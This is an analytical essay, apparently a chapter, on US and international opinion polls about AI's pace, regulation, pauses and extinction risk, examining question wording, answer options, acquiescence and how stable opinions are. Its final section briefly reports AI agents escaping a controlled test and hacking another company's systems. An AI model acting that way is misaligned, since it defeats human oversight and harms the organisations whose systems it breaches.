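| Pace | Pew Research Center | Feb 17–23, 2026; US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Pace | YouGov for *The Economist* | May 9–11, 2026; Americans | Is AI advancing too fast or too slowly? | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
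| Pace | YouGov for *The Economist* | May 29–June 1, 2026; Americans | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 65% too quickly, 22% right pace, 1% too slowly |
| Pace | AP-NORC, via Labow and the Los Angeles Times | Sept 24–28, 2026; 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pace | Ipsos, via Public Citizen | March 2026; Americans | Does the development of AI need to slow down? | 66% agree |
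| Rules | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 US adult citizens | Has the government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 26% right amount, 8% too much |
| Rules | Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23, 2026; 1,397 US adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | 74% no, 13% yes, 13% no opinion |
| Rules | Quinnipiac University Poll | Released Sept 30, 2026; US adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if development slows? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
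| Rules | Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, via The Pulse of NH | Oct 9–13, 2026; 2,545 US adults | Is the federal government doing enough to regulate AI? | Two-thirds not enough, 22% about right |
| Rules | University of Georgia for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | Oct 7–15, 2026; 1,000 likely Georgia voters | Should the government do more to regulate AI, or should companies regulate themselves? | Nearly 70% say the government should do more |
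| Pause | Verasight | July 30–Aug 4, 2025; 1,509 US adults | Do you support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks? | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Pause | Future of Life Institute | 2025; US adults | Should there be an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% yes |
| Pause | Public First for *Politico*, via The Express Tribune | Sept 13–15, 2026; 2,064 US adults | Should development pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
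| Pace and pause | Quinnipiac University Poll | Released Sept 30, 2026; US adults | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Refusal until controllable | Future of Life Institute, via Public Citizen | 2025; US adults | Should anyone develop expert-level AI, and when? | 17% never, 40% not until proven controllable and safe, 5% as quickly as possible |
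| Overall effect | Gallup with Bentley University | 2026; US adults | Does AI do more harm than good? | 39% more harm, 52% equal, 9% more good |

### The missing risk and the missing benefit

None of these questions asks whether people would accept a stated risk for a stated benefit. To find out, a pollster would have to tell respondents how likely the catastrophe is and what they stand to gain, as researchers do in surveys about some other hazards.

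Someone could truthfully tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still be willing to take a large gamble on it later. One example is the self-interested person in Bostrom's timing model who does best to wait nine years before a launch.

Support for rules doesn't amount to refusing the risk either. According to Public Citizen, almost three in four people in the Future of Life Institute's survey wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Regulators approve drugs that have dangerous side effects for a few patients, so people who want that system for AI may not be demanding zero risk, although a drug's side effects don't threaten everyone at once.

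People's answers to poll questions about a pause depend on both how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept, and a test of consent needs to separate the two. Suppose one respondent would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe but believes the real chance is 30%. Another would accept only 2% but believes the real chance is 1%. The first wants a pause and the second wants to continue, even though the first would accept more risk.

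People's beliefs about the danger are hard to measure too. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos found in October that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. When YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. These answers can be consistent, because a person can worry about something she considers unlikely. But a pollster can't infer from any of them how likely people thought the danger was when they answered a question about policy.

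The Politico question comes closest to a question about consent, because it sets risks against benefits. But respondents weren't told how large the risks were or what the benefits would be, and the phrase "good enough" may have appealed to people who were just satisfied with today's chatbots. In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Only 48% chose the pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but didn't choose the pause. They may have accepted the risk or been among the 21% who chose neither answer.

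The questions about refusing AI until it is controllable have a different limitation, which is that they don't show how much risk respondents would accept. Someone who demands that developers prove a system safe might mean that no chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and would then reject Aaronson's 2% threshold. Someone else might be satisfied by the sort of evidence that lets an airliner carry passengers. That person might also reject the threshold, but we couldn't tell from their answer to this question.

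### Expected benefits

Some results are more favorable to the claim that people would accept the risk. In the October Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally and 49% called it bad. YouGov found that 37% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives and 35% a negative one, while 17% expected a positive effect on the economy and 41% a negative one. YouGov cautions that on many subjects Americans tend to be more positive about their own lives than about other people's, so the gap may have little to do with AI.

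Hopes for medicine are especially relevant because Bostrom's case depends on them. In Annenberg's survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy. But 65% of the same sample said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so at least one in five people held both views. Quinnipiac's respondents were less hopeful about health care, with 45% expecting more harm than good and 43% the reverse. Perhaps "medical research" made people think of new cures, while "health care" made them think of talking to a machine instead of a doctor.

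Quinnipiac also asked about a definite benefit, telling people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, 81% wanted both the tool and a human, and 14% wanted the human alone. The 81% may have thought that the tool and a human together would catch more than the tool alone. But the 14% were apparently willing to give up some accuracy to have a person read the scans, which is slight evidence against the idea that people always choose whatever gives them the best chance of a long life.

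Most of the benefits that pollsters mention are modest compared with those in Bostrom's model. In the October Ipsos poll, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive and 13% that it would create many new jobs. In these polls, pollsters never asked people to consider a healthy life of 1,400 years, or even 20 extra years. A defender of AI development could fairly say that respondents have not yet weighed the risks against the benefits that are supposed to win their consent.

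### Outside the United States

All these polls asked Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide the best recent evidence from other countries. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" The average answer was on the "agree" side in every country. Support was strongest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and weakest in South Africa and India.

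Because some people agree with almost any statement, the second part of the study is more informative. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Varying these features let the researchers estimate how much each affected people's choices.

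Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. This was about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. The result in China also favored safety but was not statistically significant.

Respondents agreed less about who should be in charge. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred the government, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else. People like them make most of the decisions about AI and could easily underestimate how much safety matters to others.

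However, the study's proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and a preference for safety over innovation in those settings doesn't show what chance of extinction people would accept. Older international evidence is even less specific. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) mentions a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. KPMG published it in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

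The seven countries in the 2025 study contain a little under half of the world's population, mostly in China and India. About 4,100 respondents represent nearly three billion people. Lundgren and Tallberg matched their samples to each country's population by age, gender and education. But they used a commercial survey company, Dynata, whose panels are largely online and can easily miss people without internet access. The study also leaves out Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, which each have more than 200 million people.

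## How much do the answers depend on the wording and the options offered?

Most pollsters ask the public only one version of each question. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results on AI depend heavily on how researchers frame a question, whom they ask and when. A majority under one wording might therefore disappear under another, and anyone using polls to test a claim about consent needs to know how often this happens.

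### Two ways for an answer to change

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same options differently. For example, more patients might agree to an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it than when told that 10 in 100 die.

An option effect is a change in support for a policy caused by changing the alternative offered. For example, a patient might choose surgery over no treatment but refuse it once her doctor offers a pill that works just as well, even though her preferences haven't changed.

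If people accept a risk under one description and refuse it under another, it is hard to say what they would consent to, and neither side can rely on the answer it prefers. Answers that change with the options offered don't create this problem, but they do mean that "people would accept this risk" is an incomplete claim until somebody says what they would get by refusing.

Many changes to a question's wording add an argument for the policy or change the policy itself. If a pollster adds that 1,000 experts support a policy, people have a new reason to support it. Replacing "some kinds of AI development" with "AI research" changes the policy they are asked about.

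### The pause questions of 2023

Early in 2023 an open letter called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On April 3 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 69% said yes and 13% said no.

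Critics complained that the question gave only one side of the argument. The following week YouGov split 1,000 adult citizens into three groups and gave each a different wording. One group read nothing about the letter, another read the original question, and the third read the original question and was also told that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits.

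Later that month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried a more neutral question. In the question, Elsey and Moss wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and included the view of other technology leaders who disagreed (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023).

| Pollster and sample | What respondents read | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
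| YouGov, 20,810 adults | Over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, a third of 1,000 adult citizens | Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, a third of 1,000 adult citizens | Over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, a third of 1,000 adult citizens | The same, with the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss, 2,444 adults | Some technology leaders want a pause and others disagree | 51% | 25% |

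YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. That is right about large effects, but each group had only about 333 people, too few to detect small ones. Support was 57% without the letter and 61% with it, a difference of 4 points with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The true effect could be as large as 11 points, or zero.

The bigger change was between the two YouGov polls. The same wording got 69% support in the first and 61% in the second, a gap too large to be explained by sampling chance alone. The polls were a few days apart, and one covered all adults while the other covered only citizens. Before the pause question, people in the second poll had also answered questions about nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI, so even those who read nothing about the letter had already been asked about the subject. Support was lower in that poll, although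 such questions might be expected to raise it.

The drop to 51% in the Rethink Priorities poll is partly due to its answer options. Respondents could say they were neutral, and 20% did. YouGov's answers ran from strong support to strong opposition, and the only other option was "not sure". Among people who took a side, support was 84% in the first YouGov poll, between 72% and 76% in the second, and 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll. So support fell even without the neutral group, though it was still a clear majority.

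A later, much rougher survey got the opposite result, with more people disagreeing than agreeing with the statement "I support a pause on further AI research". It offered 1,484 Americans about ten pence each to respond. They came from Prolific, the online pool Rethink Priorities also used, so the source of volunteers can't fully explain the difference, although Rethink Priorities adjusted its results more thoroughly to match the population. The form also linked to videos in which experts warn of extinction, which should have raised support for a pause among anyone who watched them.

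The policy itself was different, however. A pause on "further AI research" sounds broader than a pause on some kinds of development, and the statement didn't specify a six-month limit or whether other countries would pause too. Some people wrote that they would support a worldwide pause but not an American one, because China would catch up. The survey is weak evidence about the size of any majority, but those comments show that people can interpret a question differently when it leaves out such details.

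The wording mattered much more when pollsters asked about the dangers and benefits of AI. YouGov set no time frame, and 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Elsey and Moss asked about specific periods, and 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within 50. A person could give all three answers consistently. But a journalist could use the polls to report either that nearly half of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity or that fewer than one in ten do.

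Questions about whether AI would do more good or more harm produced an even wider gap. Elsey and Moss compare their Rethink Priorities poll with one that Monmouth University ran a few months earlier. Monmouth found that 9% expected more good than harm and 46% expected equal amounts, whereas Rethink Priorities found 48% and 19%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people imagine something frightening. Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between the extremes, so people who leaned slightly towards "good" could say so. Because respondents weren't randomly assigned to the two versions, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

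### One electorate, three pairs of options

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, the nonprofit that Daniel Colson runs, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in online panel. It showed them three approaches to AI, two at a time (full wording in AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "no regulation", AI developers would face no new rules, and users would bear all the responsibility for illegal acts. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build in protections against extreme risks, such as people using AI to create bioweapons or AI escaping human control. Under a "ban", it would be illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until further research proved them safe.

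Support for the ban depended on the alternative offered. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

The three results fit a single ranking, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last, so they aren't evidence that voters don't know what they think about a ban. The table describes an invented electorate in which every voter's answers are consistent and the totals are within a percentage point of the institute's results.

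| Share of voters | What they think | Standards or no regulation? | Standards or ban? | Ban or no regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | standards best, no regulation worst | standards | standards | ban |
| 21% | ban best, no regulation worst | standards | ban | ban |
| 9% | standards best, ban worst | standards | standards | no regulation |
| 8% | no regulation best, ban worst | no regulation | standards | no regulation |
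| 6% | standards best, not sure about the rest | standards | standards | not sure |
| 1% | standards better than a ban, otherwise not sure | not sure | standards | not sure |
| 13% | not sure about anything | not sure | not sure | not sure |

The 42-point movement comes entirely from the people in the top row, who prefer rules to a ban and a ban to no rules. Real voters may not divide this way, because other combinations of views, including some inconsistent ones, would give the same totals. But the totals are not evidence that voters are confused.

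The answers by education give another reason to doubt that voters were confused. The AI Policy Institute (2026) reports that 63% of college graduates and 63% of everyone else preferred the ban to no regulation. When the alternative was standards, support for the ban fell to 13% among graduates and 25% among the rest. If confusion had caused the shift, we would expect a smaller shift among graduates, but theirs was larger. A degree doesn't guarantee knowledge of AI, however, and the sample included only 320 graduates.

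The AI Policy Institute itself thinks support for the ban is more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. This seems right about most of the people who chose the ban, but it doesn't account for the 21% who still wanted it when standards were also an option.

The wording gave standards an advantage, though. Standards were described as requiring companies to prevent AI from escaping human control, and a reader could easily take this to mean that the companies would succeed. People who chose standards over a ban were willing to let companies build more powerful systems, which gives defenders of AI development some support, but they may have thought the standards would remove the risk.

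### Data centres and the eight framings

The institute repeated the exercise with data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. When people chose between keeping new data centres out of their community and allowing ones with no rules specific to AI, 57% wanted to keep them out and 21% would allow them. When the data centres' AI systems had to follow guardrails, 38% wanted to keep them out and 47% would allow them. When people had to choose between the two kinds of data centre, 73% preferred the one with guardrails and 6% preferred the other.

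A single ranking again explains the results, with regulated data centres first, no data centres second and unregulated ones last. That ranking holds for the sample as a whole, but Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, between regulated data centres and none.

The change in people's views on having a data centre nearby is harder to explain, because the guardrails combined safety rules, security standards, transparency, protection from extreme risks and help for workers who lose their jobs. Someone who worries only about jobs might accept the data centre because workers would get retraining. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from earlier in the year found 49% against local data centres, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. That level of opposition falls between the institute's two figures, perhaps because people who aren't told what rules would apply make different guesses about them.

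The institute also reports support of 59% to 78% on eight questions about federal oversight. It calls the questions "framings" and says support holds up across them, but they cover several different proposals, including voluntary testing, compulsory testing and a formal review before release. The 19-point range therefore doesn't measure how much wording matters.

Support for oversight depended more clearly on the alternative offered. It was 78% when the alternative was no regulation, 65% when it was voluntary review, and 62% when companies would write and check their own standards. The share choosing the alternative rose from 8% to 22% and then 24%. Few companies publicly argue that AI makers should bear no responsibility for anything, so the 78% measures support against a position with few defenders. The 62% is a better guide to how the public divides when each side has a plausible proposal.

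Two of the eight questions come close to a test of wording, because both concern a formal review of advanced models before release. In one, the institute gave the arguments for and against the review and asked whether people supported it. In the other, it compared the review to the approval of new drugs and offered light-touch oversight as the alternative. Support was 65% in one and 68% in the other.

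Although the institute's description of its methods mentions split-sample experiments, its published tables show all 1,007 people answering each of the paired questions about bans, standards and data centres. Asking the same people every question makes it possible to check whether their answers are consistent, but earlier questions could influence later ones. If people saw the questions in the published order, they had read about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control several times before they reached the question about the ban.

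### The pull towards agreement

The highest numbers in the institute's survey come from three agree/disagree items. In one, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. In another, which combined two claims, 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure this risk is addressed. In the third, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

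Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever one reads, may have raised all three figures. The best evidence on its size is from a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to AI and other minds. The survey found that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the same people rated a statement opposing such regulation, 37% agreed. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least 8% agreed with both statements.

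*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the average ratings that 1,099 respondents gave a supportive statement and its opposite, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). Someone who rates the supportive statement 5 should rate its opposite 3, so consistent answers add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30. If acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, raised both averages equally, it added about 0.15 of a point to each. That effect is small, although seeing both statements may have prompted some people to correct themselves. An effect of this size would lower the AI Policy Institute's 82% but still leave a majority.

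A more serious problem is that people can agree with several policies without saying which they would choose. On the same scale, the average rating was 4.79 for three items about slowing AI down and 4.71 for three items about banning advanced forms of it, which makes a ban look about as popular as a slowdown. But when the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between policies, most of those who might accept a ban preferred something milder.

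In the institute's own survey, 82% agreed that superhuman AI should not be built until companies can control it, while 21% chose a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe over standards. The two proposals are quite similar, yet at least 48% of the sample must have agreed with the first and also chosen standards over the ban. They may have thought that standards would meet the condition they had just endorsed. A campaigner who quotes the 82% as support for a ban would be wrong about many of these people.

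Support looks lower still when people pick policies from a list. In the survey behind Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, also from June 2026, people could tick any of the ideas they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular, a tax-and-dividend scheme, got 39.9%. The format may lower such figures, because people can leave a box unticked without seeming to oppose the idea, and those in a hurry may tick only one or two. But only 8.7% chose doing nothing, close to the 8% who preferred no regulation to standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

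### The sponsor's interest

Sponsors decide which questions to ask, and an organisation that wants stricter rules has a reason to choose questions that make those rules look popular. One check is to compare a sponsor's results with those of a pollster that has no stake in the matter. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited. Later the same month, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. The institute's sample was no gloomier overall than Pew's and had twice the share of enthusiasts, although Pew's "equally both" option probably attracted some people from each side.

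The institute also reports that it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023 and that the results were similar. This is a reason to trust its panel, but it doesn't show whether the wording affected the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

Other sponsors have more obvious interests. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens. The poll found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America must lead China in technology. Two other polls point the same way, which lessens the suspicion that the sponsor worded its question to make the rivalry with China sound unimportant. Pew Research Center found that only 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important for the United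 States to lead the world in AI. Fox News, which interviewed most of its respondents by telephone, found that voters ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

These checks suggest that sponsors did not create the public's caution. Sponsors can influence the results more through the options they offer. If the AI Policy Institute had offered only a ban or no regulation, it could have reported, without changing the question's wording, that voters want to ban more powerful AI by nearly four to one.

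### The costs that questions leave out

A safety rule sounds worse when a poll mentions its drawbacks, but slower progress, the drawback pollsters mention most, seems to make little difference. According to the Sentience Institute, the AI Policy Institute asked in 2023 whether people preferred to slow AI down or speed it up, using a brief and a more detailed version of the question. Support for slowing down was 72% in both versions, while support for speeding up rose from 8% in the brief version to 15% in the detailed one. The extra detail apparently led some undecided people to choose speeding up, but changed the minds of few who wanted to slow down.

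Rivalry with China is a more demanding test, because it gives people a reason to think American caution would be pointless. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when registered voters had to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36% of Americans already consider China more advanced in AI, while only 12% consider the United States more advanced and a third aren't sure. People who believe America is behind may not feel that they are giving anything up by choosing stricter rules.

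Support was lower when the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards. The question included the objection that China would continue developing AI without restrictions. People were in favour by 55% to 26%, the narrowest margin for any of the institute's safety proposals. We can't attribute this to the China objection alone, because the question also included a warning that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies. To isolate the effect of the China objection, the institute would have had to leave it out for a random half of the sample.

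Recent experiments do use random assignment, but they test other costs and benefits. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, where the proposals also varied in other ways, those aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a 12-point gap. When the AI Policy Institute asked Americans to choose directly between a focus on safety review and a focus on AI's opportunities, they chose safety review by 69% to 19%. The two studies covered different people and policies, and some pairs in the experiment had the same aim, which shrinks its gap. Still, the comparison suggests that safety can look more decisive when it is the only thing people have to judge.

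*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans that is closer to the defender's concern. The researchers gave people either a favourable or an unfavourable account of AI's effects on the environment. The favourable account reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidies. Hearing about a benefit can therefore make people less keen on regulation, even when the benefit is much less personal than a longer life. This is not strictly a framing effect, because the two accounts gave people different information.

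None of these questions mentions delayed medicine, the harm that matters most in Bostrom's argument. The AI Policy Institute's report says that opponents of regulation point to faster drug discovery, but its questions leave this out. They include warnings about red tape, slower innovation and too much government control, and a voter could read these without realising that a pause might delay a treatment she needs.

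### What stays the same

Very few people want AI to go unregulated under any of the wordings or sets of options in these polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 8% chose no regulation when the alternative was standards, and 17% did when the alternative was a ban. On this evidence, a defender would be wrong to claim that most Americans would be happy for companies to proceed without binding rules.

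Support for stopping AI development is much less stable. It depends on how long the pause would last, whether other countries would join and, above all, whether people can choose strict rules instead. Many people may see a pause as the second-best way to make AI safe. That would help explain why a pause got more support in *Politico*'s question, which didn't offer slowing down as an option, than stopping got in Quinnipiac's.

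The size of the majority for rules also depends on the question, most of all among young people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 75% of voters under 35 preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and 8% preferred no regulation. But when the institute described a bill requiring safety tests and gave the arguments on both sides, only 46% of the same group supported it and 32% opposed it. Among voters aged 65 and over, 84% preferred standards and 83% supported the bill. The 29-point drop among younger voters is too large to ignore, though the group had only 215 people and some may have answered carelessly.

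## How settled are these opinions?

Some of the younger voters who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation but didn't support the bill requiring safety tests may have had no firm opinion about either. Anyone who predicts what people would consent to assumes that their views are steady enough to predict, so it matters whether respondents would give the same answers next month.

### Guesses and mixed feelings

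The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews with the same group of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, but they didn't seem to be changing their minds. If they had been, more should have switched over four years than over two. But the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest had non-attitudes, answering more or less at random.

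John Zaller, another political scientist, gave a gentler explanation in 1992. He thought most people hold conflicting considerations. A woman might believe that AI will help cure diseases, fear that it will take her son's job, and remember a frightening film about it. When an interviewer asks for her opinion, she answers from whatever comes to mind first. If two-thirds of her considerations count against rapid development, she will say "too fast" about two times in three. Her answers vary, but over many interviews they reflect the balance of what she believes.

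Both explanations predict that people will change their answers when a pollster interviews them again. If Converse is right, the changes are mostly noise, and people will also answer questions about things that don't exist, like the politician Ipsos invented. If Zaller is right, answers should shift with the news and with earlier questions in the survey. People with no opinion should often choose "don't know" when they can, while people with mixed feelings may prefer a middle answer.

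In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 19% of Americans didn't know whether AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and 20% thought the two were about equal. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 22% of respondents to the *Politico* survey didn't know whether to pause or continue AI development. The share was only 13% among people who voted for the left in 2024 and 16% among those who voted for the right, so it must have been above 22% among everyone else, many of whom presumably didn't vote.

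The undecided group can be larger still when people can answer "maybe". In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns the public about threats to humanity's survival, asked Americans whether AI labs should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. On average 24% said yes, 37% maybe and 39% no. That month YouGov found clear majorities in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but it didn't offer "maybe" as an answer. The nonprofit surveyed only 300 people and described the pause differently, but its result suggests that much of the support YouGov found was tentative.

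People seem least settled when they have to give a number. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024), Public First asked Americans in March 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. Less than three months later, Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. Public First had offered six answers, of which 1% was the third-lowest, so people without a figure in mind may have picked something near the middle.

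*General attitudes toward AI*, a report on a 2018 survey by the AI policy research group GovAI, also suggests that respondents may improvise their probabilities. They rated the chances of 15 global disasters, and their average answers implied that about eight would happen within ten years. A claim that people would accept a 2% or 20% risk depends on this kind of number.

Guesswork is a reason to doubt a majority for caution only if the guesses lean towards caution. Suppose that 70% of respondents favour a pause, but 40% of the sample have no opinion and choose between the two answers at random. These guessers contribute 20 points of the 70. The other 50 points come from the 60% with real opinions, so 83% of the people who have an opinion favour a pause. Random guessing pulls results towards an even split and makes a real majority look smaller. If all the guessers chose the pause because it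 sounded safer, however, the same 70% would mean that only half of the people with opinions favour it.

### A steady total can hide changes of mind

Suppose that a pollster interviews 300 people twice, a year apart, and finds 70% support for a pause both times.

| | Support in year two | Oppose in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in year one | 160 | 50 | 210 |
| Oppose in year one | 50 | 40 | 90 |
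| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

A third of these people changed sides, but total support stayed the same because equal numbers switched each way. More than half of the original opponents became supporters. Only 53% of the sample supported the pause both times, a much smaller majority than supported it each time.

If everyone had the same mixed feelings and a 70% chance of saying yes on any given day, support would stay at about 70%, but 42% of people (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) would change their answer between two interviews. So a poll result that never moves could come from a public that has made up its mind or from one in which nobody has.

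To learn how firmly each person holds a view, a pollster has to interview the same people again and publish how many gave the same answer. None of the AI polls discussed here does this over weeks or years. They do show whether public opinion as a whole has changed, which is enough to test a claim that most people would accept a risk.

### The trend since 2018

In GovAI's 2018 survey, 41% of Americans supported the further development of AI and 22% opposed it, while 28% were neutral and 10% didn't know. Before answering, respondents read a definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list that included translation and diagnosing disease. Support was lower, at 31%, and opposition higher, at 27%, when GovAI asked about developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person, according to AI Impacts.

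Long-run data on these attitudes are rare, as Our World in Data points out, because most pollsters ask a question only once. Comparing different pollsters' results is risky, because they can differ by 15 points within weeks even when the statement is the same. In June and July 2023, three organizations asked people whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to AI Impacts' list, 55% agreed in YouGov's survey, 59% in Rethink Priorities' and 70% in the AI Policy Institute's, which covered only voters.

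Caution about the speed of AI seems to have grown by more than that. In March 2023, just before the open letter calling for a pause, Public First found that 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% to keep roughly the same pace and 11% to accelerate it. In February 2026, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. The questions differ, so the rise may not be a full 30 points, but it is probably real.

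Questions that a single pollster has repeated, in the same or similar words, give a more mixed picture.

| Question | Pollster | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI could end the human race? | YouGov | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023 |
| Do you support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? | YouGov, via AI Impacts | 58% in mid-April 2023, 56% in June 2023 |
| Does AI do more harm than good? | Gallup | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
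| Will AI's effects on society be negative? | YouGov | 35% in June 2023, 47% in March 2026 |
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? | Reuters/Ipsos, via The Straits Times | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September 2026 |

YouGov asked more than 20,000 people the extinction question, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), in April and asked it again seven months later. Concern fell slightly, if at all, even though the open letter was no longer in the news. Support for the pause also held up over the two months after the letter.

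Opinion has changed most clearly on AI's effects on society. AI Impacts reports that 35% expected negative effects in June 2023. YouGov found 34% and then 40% in two later surveys, and 47% by March 2026. YouGov (2026) also found that only 16% expected positive effects, down from 29% in 2023. In Gallup's polls, by contrast, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell by nine points and then rose by eight.

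The share of adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, but the age mix of that group changed. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% to 47%. If they are about a fifth of all adults, the share among adults 30 and over must have fallen by five or six points.

The political parties have also switched positions on AI. In 2018 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support developing it, even after GovAI adjusted for education, income and other traits. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Most of the change seems to be on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose from 42%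 to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

Zaller's theory predicts this sort of split, because people tend to accept arguments from politicians they trust. The Blaze reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 and that President Trump rejected the idea. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. If their supporters are following these cues, either man could shift many answers by changing his position. But conservatives were as worried about extinction in 2026 as in 2023, so at least some of the concern doesn't depend on a party leader's approval.

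### The summer of 2026

Several alarming stories came out in the months before the latest polls. OpenAI revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and leading AI companies called for a slowdown. If the public's caution were mainly a reaction to such news, the latest polls should have shown a sharp rise in it.

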